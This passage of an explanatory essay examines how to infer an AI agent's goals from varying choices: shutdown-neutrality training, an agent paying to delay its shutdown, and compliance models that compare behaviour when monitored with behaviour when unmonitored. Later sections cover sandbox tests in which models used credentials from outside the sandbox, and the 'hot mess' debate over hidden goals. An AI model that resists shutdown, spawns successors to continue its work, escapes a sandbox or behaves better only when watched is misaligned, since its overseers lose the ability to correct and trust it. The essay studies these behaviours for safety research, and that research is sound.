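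Improving one option and charging the agent to change the odds would help to tell these apart. The last two columns give the odds of early and late shutdown before and after the agent pays.

| Agent | The long trajectory gets a better score | Pay to go from 60/40 to 30/70? | Pay to go from 90/10 to 50/50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided between the lengths | Still mixes | Never | Never |
| Indifferent between the two trajectories | Always takes the long one | Never | Never |
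| Wants even odds | Still mixes | Never | Yes, if the price is low |
| Favours a different length from run to run | Still mixes | On about half of runs | On about half of runs |

The trained models' results are evidence against indifference. The available scores varied from prompt to prompt, and an average neutrality of 0.998 means that the split stayed close to even on nearly all of them.

The payment test has not yet separated indecision from a wish for even odds. In the speech example, paying makes the odds slightly less even, so an agent that wanted even odds would also refuse. In the earlier overseer example, paying moved the odds from 90/10 to 25/75, which is more even, so such an agent might have accepted. Prompts that start at 90/10 and offer 50/50 for a small payment would be more informative. It would also help to offer earlier shutdown for a payment, since every payment in the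 June tests bought a later one. An agent that had learned to prefer early shutdown would pass those tests by refusing to pay, even though it might pay to be switched off sooner.

Thornley and colleagues would reply that they make claims only about behaviour. On their definition, an agent that mixes lacks a preference, whatever led it to mix. Cullen and colleagues add that the definition fits how we talk about people. If someone who chooses A over B 70% of the time really preferred A, they would be "deliberately choosing a dispreferred option" the other 30% of the time, which seems irrational.

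That argument leaves out noise and slips, which can lead someone who prefers A to take B without meaning to. The definition is harmless as shorthand, but the safety of the proposal depends on a further claim, that agents which mix when the choice is free will also refuse to give anything up to get one option over another. An agent that favours a different length from run to run lacks a preference on this definition, but on some runs it still gives something up to get the length it favours. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such behaviour because it is wasteful. That is plausible for a capable agent whose training includes both kinds of choice, but it does not follow from the definition.

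The trained models do not meet the standard this definition sets. To be neutral in the sense that matters for shutdown, an agent must refuse to pay every time. Qwen pays with an average probability of 30%, so by the same definition it has no preference between paying and refusing. The result also depends on the temperature. If every prompt had the average probabilities, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would cut Qwen's probability of paying from 30% to about 1%, while Qwen would still choose the long trajectory in 44% of free choices. With greedy decoding, Qwen would never pay, but it would also choose the short trajectory every time, which counts as a preference for early shutdown.

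### Predictions still to test

Cullen and colleagues left the payment test for future work in April, and the June version includes it. Thornley and colleagues also planned to check whether current language-model agents already refuse to pay for shifts between options they have no preference between. That would test the ice-cream principle directly, without DReST training.

The June version lists several further gaps. The researchers have not tried DReST on agents that operate a computer or browse the web, where a task takes many steps. They have measured an agent's usefulness only relative to the trajectory length it chose, not by how much it achieves overall. They also want to know whether a lack of preference about shutdown survives in unfamiliar situations better than other trained goals do. The proposal depends on this, because it is meant to keep an agent safe when the rest of its training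 has gone wrong. They are optimistic because trajectory length is easy to observe and therefore easy to reward correctly.

An agent that accepts its own shutdown might still create other agents that carry on its work, and this objection has only a partial answer. In a discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that the proposal does not rule this out, since the agent would create other agents if doing so helped at every trajectory length. The reply is that exact copies would share the original's neutrality, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice in time to intervene.

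## Inferring an agent's goals from choices that vary

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the agent learns behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Researchers developed it so that machines could learn what people want by watching them. The company with the purchasing agent has the same problem with the roles swapped, since it wants to infer a machine's goal from what the machine does.

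### Noisily rational choice

The first methods, from Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, most of the field then moved to a 2008 model by Ziebart and co-authors. It assumes a "noisily rational" agent, which takes action $a$ with probability

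$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(b\,V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(b\,V(a'))}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$. This is the softmax again, with $b = 1/T$, so a higher $b$ means less noise. This $b$ is unrelated to the penalty weight $b$ in the training objective.

From the 70/30 split, the company can tell only that $b$ times the value gap is 0.85. If it assumes $b$ is 5 when it is really 1, it will infer a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.85. As with temperature, this error does little harm if $b$ is the same everywhere, because the ranking and the trade-offs stay the same.

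Agents may find some comparisons easier than others, in which case assuming a single $b$ distorts the inferred goal. Suppose an agent values a €100 saving and a week's faster delivery equally, at 1 each. Prices are prominent in the quotes, so $b$ is 2 for price comparisons, but delivery terms are in the small print, so $b$ is 0.5 for those. The agent picks the cheaper of two otherwise equal suppliers 88% of the time and the faster one 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes a $b$ of 1 for both comparisons infers values of 2 and 0.5, and concludes that the agent would pay only €25 for the faster delivery.

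Assuming too high a $b$ also makes the analyst overconfident. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B under one candidate goal and 1 less under the other. The agent has the first goal and a true $b$ of 1, so it still orders from B 27% of the time. If the first order the analyst sees goes to B, the evidence favours the wrong goal by 2.7 to 1. An analyst who assumes a $b$ of 5 would calculate those odds as 148 to 1.

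The inference depends on how an agent's error rate changes with the stakes, as well as on the rate itself. If an agent chooses a bad supplier on 2% of orders whatever the stakes, an analyst who assumes softmax noise will infer a gap of 3.9 (at a $b$ of 1) between any good supplier and any bad one. The agent will then seem not to care whether a mistake costs €10 or €10,000.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose supplier B charges €50 to open an account but is €10 cheaper per order, so B would save the company €150 over 20 orders. An agent that wants to save money but considers only the current order will choose A on every run. An analyst who assumes that the agent plans ahead, with some random error, will conclude that it values something about A at more than €150. Further runs will only strengthen this conclusion, because the agent makes the same error each time. Armstrong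 and Mindermann cite work by Evans and co-authors in which the analyst infers such planning biases together with the preferences, which works if the analyst has thought of the right bias.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an analyst must assume something about an agent's errors to infer its goals, however much data they have. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The analyst already knows the agent's behaviour $\pi$ in every situation and looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$.

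Their formal setting has deterministic behaviour, but the purchasing agent's 70/30 split has the same problem:

| Goal | How the agent turns the goal into orders |
|---|---|
| A is worth 0.85 more than B | Noisily rational, with $b$ = 1 |
| B is worth 0.85 more than A | Noisily perverse, with $b$ = −1 |
| Nothing matters | A fixed habit of ordering 70/30 |
| Only a 70/30 mixture matters | Perfect optimisation |

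In principle, more tests would not help. The analyst knows $\pi$ completely, so they already know how the agent would respond to every discount and every extra quote, and any goal could produce all of those responses if paired with a strange enough planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length $K$ of the shortest program that describes something. For any pair $(p, R)$ that fits, running the planner $p$ on the reward $R$ produces the behaviour $\pi$, so $K(\pi)$ can exceed $K(p, R)$ by at most a small constant. The explanation "no goal, fixed habit" needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few more lines of code, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The perverse agent is also about as simple as the rational one, because turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs.

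They also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is longer than these. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that an explanation contains information that the behaviour does not.

Inferring an agent's goals from its choices requires assuming something that observation can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they went wrong. They count noisy rationality as one such assumption, but consider it too strong.

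Another approach is to estimate an agent's errors on tasks where its goal is known, then use those estimates to infer its goal elsewhere. The company could tell the agent to buy the cheapest part, measure how often it fails at each price difference and in each position on the list, and correct for those errors when its instructions leave the choice open. This seems the most practical option for AI agents, which can do thousands of calibration tasks. The correction fails if the agent makes different mistakes when it has a preference of its own.

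In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the milder assumption that an agent's utility can depend on its action and on the true state of the world, but not directly on the information in the prompt. Without that restriction, one could explain any behavior by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does. The restriction lets them test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions, even if nobody knows its utilities. The test covers a broad class of noisy agents that includes softmax choice and random utility.

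In medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a disease in one conversation and for a decision in another. Among patients with the same stated probability, a model's decisions still helped to predict who was ill, although only slightly for the strongest models. The stated probability therefore left out something relevant that the model knew. Random decisions would not have helped with prediction either, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. For the purchasing agent, a similar pair of questions about late deliveries would help to distinguish a belief that A is reliable from a liking for A.

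### Two sets of preferences in one agent

The company may mainly want to know whether the agent follows the company's preferences or its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI whose choices mix the two. Each part follows Luce's rule of choosing options in proportion to their weights:

$$P(i) = \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

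The user's weights are $u$ and the AI's own weights are $v$. The sums cover the options on the menu. Alignment is the similarity between $u$ and $v$. Compliance, $\alpha$, is the probability that the AI follows the user on a given occasion.

Suleymanov's first example can be restated with suppliers A, B and C in place of abstract options. The user's weights for them are 3, 2 and 1, the agent's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and compliance is one half.

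| Menu | User's preferences | Agent's own preferences | Observed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50%, 33%, 17% | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A, B | 60%, 40% | 33%, 67% | 47%, 53% |
| A, C | 75%, 25% | 25%, 75% | 50%, 50% |
| B, C | 67%, 33% | 40%, 60% | 53%, 47% |

The agent looks perfectly indifferent when choosing from the full menu, although it is following two opposite rankings. Its choices between pairs show that it isn't indifferent. It chooses A and B equally often when C is available, but without C it chooses B 53% of the time and A 47%, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

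The violation arises because removing C affects the two parts differently. Half of the orders based on the agent's own preferences go to C, but only a sixth of those based on the user's do. On the full menu, the user's preferences, which favour A, therefore account for 62.5% of the orders for A or B. Without C, they account for only 50%, so A's share of those orders falls too.

If the company also knows what the user would choose, it can calculate compliance from this shift. Let $S$ be the full menu and $T$ the menu with only A and B. Write $P(A,S)$ for the agent's observed probability of choosing A from $S$, and $H(A,S)$ for the user's. Then

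$$\alpha = \frac{P(A,S)P(B,T) - P(B,S)P(A,T)}{P(A,S)H(B,T) + H(A,S)P(B,T) - P(A,T)H(B,S) - H(A,T)P(B,S)}$$

The numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so $\alpha$ is one half. Subtracting half of the user's probabilities from the observed ones and doubling the remainder gives the agent's own preferences on the full menu, which are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

The method needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that A's share of the A and B orders falls from 50% to 47%, the company would need about 5,300 runs with three suppliers and 3,500 with two. Detecting that the agent departs from the user's preferences at all would take far fewer runs, because 33% for A is well below 50%.

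If the agent's choices match the user's exactly, it may share the user's preferences, or it may have very different ones and comply perfectly. We cannot tell these cases apart by observing choices, however many we collect. Suleymanov points out that they differ greatly in risk. A small drop in compliance does no damage if the preferences match but may do a lot if they are opposed.

Outside the laboratory, the company may see only the agent's orders. Swapping $u$ with $v$ and $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the company can at best recover both sets of weights without knowing whose they are. Suleymanov proves that four options are enough for this, barring coincidences. In a second example, the user's weights are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the agent's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and compliance is 75%. The equations for the second option allow mixing proportions of 75/25 or 59/41,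 and those for the third allow 75/25 or 94/6, so only 75/25 fits both. The company would learn that the orders follow two opposed rankings, one of them three-quarters of the time, but not which ranking is the user's.

A violation of independence also may not show a second set of preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly inferior investment could greatly change the odds between the other two, and a hidden goal isn't needed to explain that result. Suleymanov's model has a built-in check, because the formula must give the same $\alpha$ for every pair and menu that shows a violation. Suppose an agent chooses exactly as the user would between A and B, but a third quote distorts its choice. The formula then gives a compliance of 1 even though the agent's choices differ from the user's, which the model doesn't allow. If every menu contained some distortion, the company might need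 many menus to notice the problem.

Suleymanov suggests measuring whether an AI behaves better when watched by comparing its compliance in monitored tests with its compliance in the field. The user's weights from the tests could show which recovered ranking is the user's and which is the AI's, provided the user's preferences are the same in both settings.

### What a misbehaviour rate can hide

Safety evaluations usually report how often a model misbehaves, and these rates are also stochastic choice data. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

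A rate of 39% could mean that the model misbehaves on 39% of runs in every scenario, or on every run in 39% of scenarios. One run per scenario can't distinguish these, but two runs can:

| | Misbehaves both times | Once | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% of runs in every scenario | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Every run in 39% of scenarios | 39% | 0% | 61% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If $p$ is the misbehaviour rate in a scenario and $\bar p$ its average over scenarios, two runs disagree in a proportion of scenarios equal to

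$$D = 2\,[\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)]$$

If two runs disagreed in 24% of scenarios, for instance, the variance between scenarios would be about half of its maximum.

If the agent misbehaves at the same 3.1% rate in every scenario, it has a 96% chance of misbehaving at least once when it does any one of these tasks 100 times. If the misbehaviour is confined to 3.1% of scenarios, the other tasks are safe however often the agent repeats them, and the developers have a reproducible failure to study.

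The fall from 39% to 3.1% is similarly ambiguous. Training may have made misbehaviour about twelve times rarer in every scenario, or it may have eliminated it in 92% of the scenarios that used to fail and left the rest unchanged. A uniform fall would not necessarily reflect a change in what the model favours. If a single token determined whether the model misbehaved, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.13 would reduce the rate from 39% to 3.1% without changing the logits. Lowering it would have no effect in scenarios where the model always misbehaves.

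Repeated runs cannot replace a wide range of scenarios. With 100 scenarios and 50 runs of each, the standard error of the 39% is 0.7 percentage points if the model misbehaves at the same rate in every scenario. If it always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, the standard error is 4.9 points, the same as with a single run of each. Reliably detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take about 120,000 independent scenarios per model, so the two newer models are effectively tied.

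*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) applies this kind of sorting to ordinary task failures in 11 families of frontier models. It separates tasks in which an agent always succeeds, always fails, or sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When an agent always failed at a task, it tended to take the same wrong path each time. In the mixed tasks, agents gradually drifted away from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs shared. Developers could sort misbehaviour in the same way, and should look for a goal in the tasks where an agent always misbehaves.

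Consistent choices don't establish a goal, though. A model could take a forbidden credentials file on every run because it misreads an instruction every time. To find out why, the developers could change one feature of the scenario at a time. If the model leaves the file alone when it can finish the task without it, it was probably taking the file to finish the task. If it stops taking the file when the instruction is clearer, it had probably misunderstood. Neither test is much use if the original scenario has been run only once.

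### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failing models consistently pursue the wrong thing or fail in a different way each time. They split a model's error into the part that comes from its average behaviour and the part that comes from its variation around that average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. If misbehaviour is scored as 1 and good behaviour as 0, and error is squared, a scenario with misbehaviour rate $p$ has a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$.

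| Pattern | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% of runs in every scenario | 0.152 | 0.238 | 61% |
| Every run in 39% of scenarios | 0.390 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.1% of runs in every scenario | 0.001 | 0.030 | 97% |
| Every run in 3.1% of scenarios | 0.031 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and safety questions, with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

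Model size had mixed effects. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest. In a toy experiment, networks learned to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function, and the larger ones reduced bias faster than variance. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

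Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The critics accept the measurements but dispute what they mean. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a proportion doesn't measure the amount of error. A very capable model that rarely errs could score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Similarly, in the table above, error-incoherence would rise from 61% to 97% if misbehaviour fell from 39% to 3.1% of runs in every scenario. In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

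Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the main argument in a separate reply. He argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. He also noted that more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of three settings. One was the toy experiment and the other was a survey of people's opinions about AIs, animals and organisations, so the evidence from actual language models is weaker than that count suggests.

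His point about secret goals holds if the circumstances are the same on every run. Suppose an agent always misbehaves when it sees a particular cue, and the cue appears in 3% of runs. Pooling all the runs gives an error-incoherence of 97%, even though the agent responds to the cue the same way every time. This concern applies to the study itself, which varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random draw when sampling answers to the science and general-knowledge questions. An agent may also vary its choices on purpose. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that a perfect player of a game that rewards unpredictability would count as heavily incoherent.

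The finding about length has a rival explanation too. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, in which case the finding would reflect the questions and not the models. One of the hot mess paper's results is also evidence against length as the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4. Perhaps models both reason for longer and answer less consistently on the runs where their reasoning has gone wrong.

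For the purchasing company, high variance is evidence that the agent doesn't reliably pursue one fixed goal in fixed circumstances. But the company can't tell from the variance alone whether the cause is noisy values, slips, hedging or a criterion that changes between runs. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and different fixes.

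### Which test separates which readings

The next table starts from the 70/30 split. The column for noisy values assumes independent noise of a fixed size, and the row on temperature assumes that a single token determines the choice.

| Test | Noisy values | Slip | Deliberate mix | Indifference | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the order | A's share rises to 84% | Still 70% | Still a mix | Still 70% | Still 70% |
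| Add D, worse than A in every respect | Some orders for D, fewer the worse it is | As many for D as for B | None for D if hedging, some if it likes randomness | None for D | None for D |
| Improve B slightly | A's share falls a little | Still 70%, unless B is now better | Mix shifts a little, in either direction | B every time | Possibly no change |
| Add a third serious option, C | Odds of A to B unchanged | B and C get equal shares, if A is still best | A's or B's share may rise | C gets orders only if it ties or wins | C gets orders if nothing beats it |
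| Repeat in one conversation, with notice | Varies again, or copies its first answer | Mostly A, perhaps with corrections | A planned balance, such as seven and three | Any pattern | Any pattern |
| Offer a free coin flip | Sometimes takes it | Takes it as often as B | Takes it if the odds suit | May take it | May take it |
| Charge for the coin flip | Takes it less as the fee rises | Takes it as often as B | May pay if it can't mix for free | Never pays | May pay a small fee |
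| Swap the order of the quotes | Still favours A | Still favours A | Same mix | Split may reverse | Split may reverse |
| Lower the temperature | A's share rises | A's share rises, if the slip is in the draw | A's share rises, unless it uses a random-number tool | The favoured supplier's share rises | The favoured supplier's share rises |

No single test in the table distinguishes all five readings, and the last distinguishes hardly any. Swapping the quotes is a good first test because it is easy to run and a large position effect would spoil the other tests. The dominated option and the small improvement then provide most of the evidence for telling the readings apart.

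An agent whose criterion changes from run to run fits none of the columns. It looks undecided because it never picks the dominated supplier, may not react to larger stakes or a slight improvement, and keeps the same split when the quotes swap places. The coin can help tell the two apart, because an agent with a changing criterion has a definite favourite on any one run and should never flip, even for free, while an undecided agent might.

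The undecided agent may pay a small fee for a coin flip between A and B if it ranks one option above another only when that option is better on both cost and reliability. Suppose A is cheaper and B is more reliable. Even with the fee, the flip has a lower expected cost than B and a higher expected reliability than A. Neither supplier beats the flip on both criteria, so the agent may pick the flip.

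In experiments on people, paying for a coin flip was good evidence of a wish to randomize. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because softmax noise can also lead the model to pay. If A leads B by 0.85 and the coin flip is worth the average of the two, noise alone would make the agent choose a free flip 31% of the time. With a fee worth 0.2, it would still choose the flip 27% of the time. The company needs a control, such as a supplier whose terms lie halfway between A's and B's after the same fee. If the agent chooses the coin flip clearly more often than it orders from that supplier, it seems to value the randomness itself.

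### Repeating the question in a row

The main evidence that some people vary their answers on purpose came from asking them the same question several times in a row, and it assumed that noise hardly changes within a few seconds. That assumption fails for a language model, because the software draws a new random number for every token. In random utility terms, every answer has fresh Gumbel noise. Even if the logits are identical each time, an agent with a 70% chance of choosing A will give mixed answers in 63% of conversations that ask the question three times, without any intention to vary.

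Consistent choices are also hard to interpret, because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it may simply repeat them. An agent that chose B by chance and then copied that answer twice would appear to firmly prefer B. Separate calls prevent the copying, but the agent then lacks the information that the question will be repeated, which the test requires.

The company can still learn something from the pattern of repeated answers. Suppose it tells the model that it will ask ten times and that only one answer, drawn at random, will become an order. If nearly every conversation contains exactly seven As, which is too regular for independent draws, the model's later answers depend on how many As it has already given. Where the software allows greedy decoding, a switch from A to B within a conversation is also informative, because no random draw could have caused it.

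Even a perfect balance of sevens and threes could be a habit learned from training text, because people writing "random" sequences tend to balance them. The company could check by announcing that supplier D, which is worse than A in every respect, will replace B in the ten choices. A hedging agent should then choose A all ten times, while an agent only imitating random-looking sequences will probably still mix A and D.
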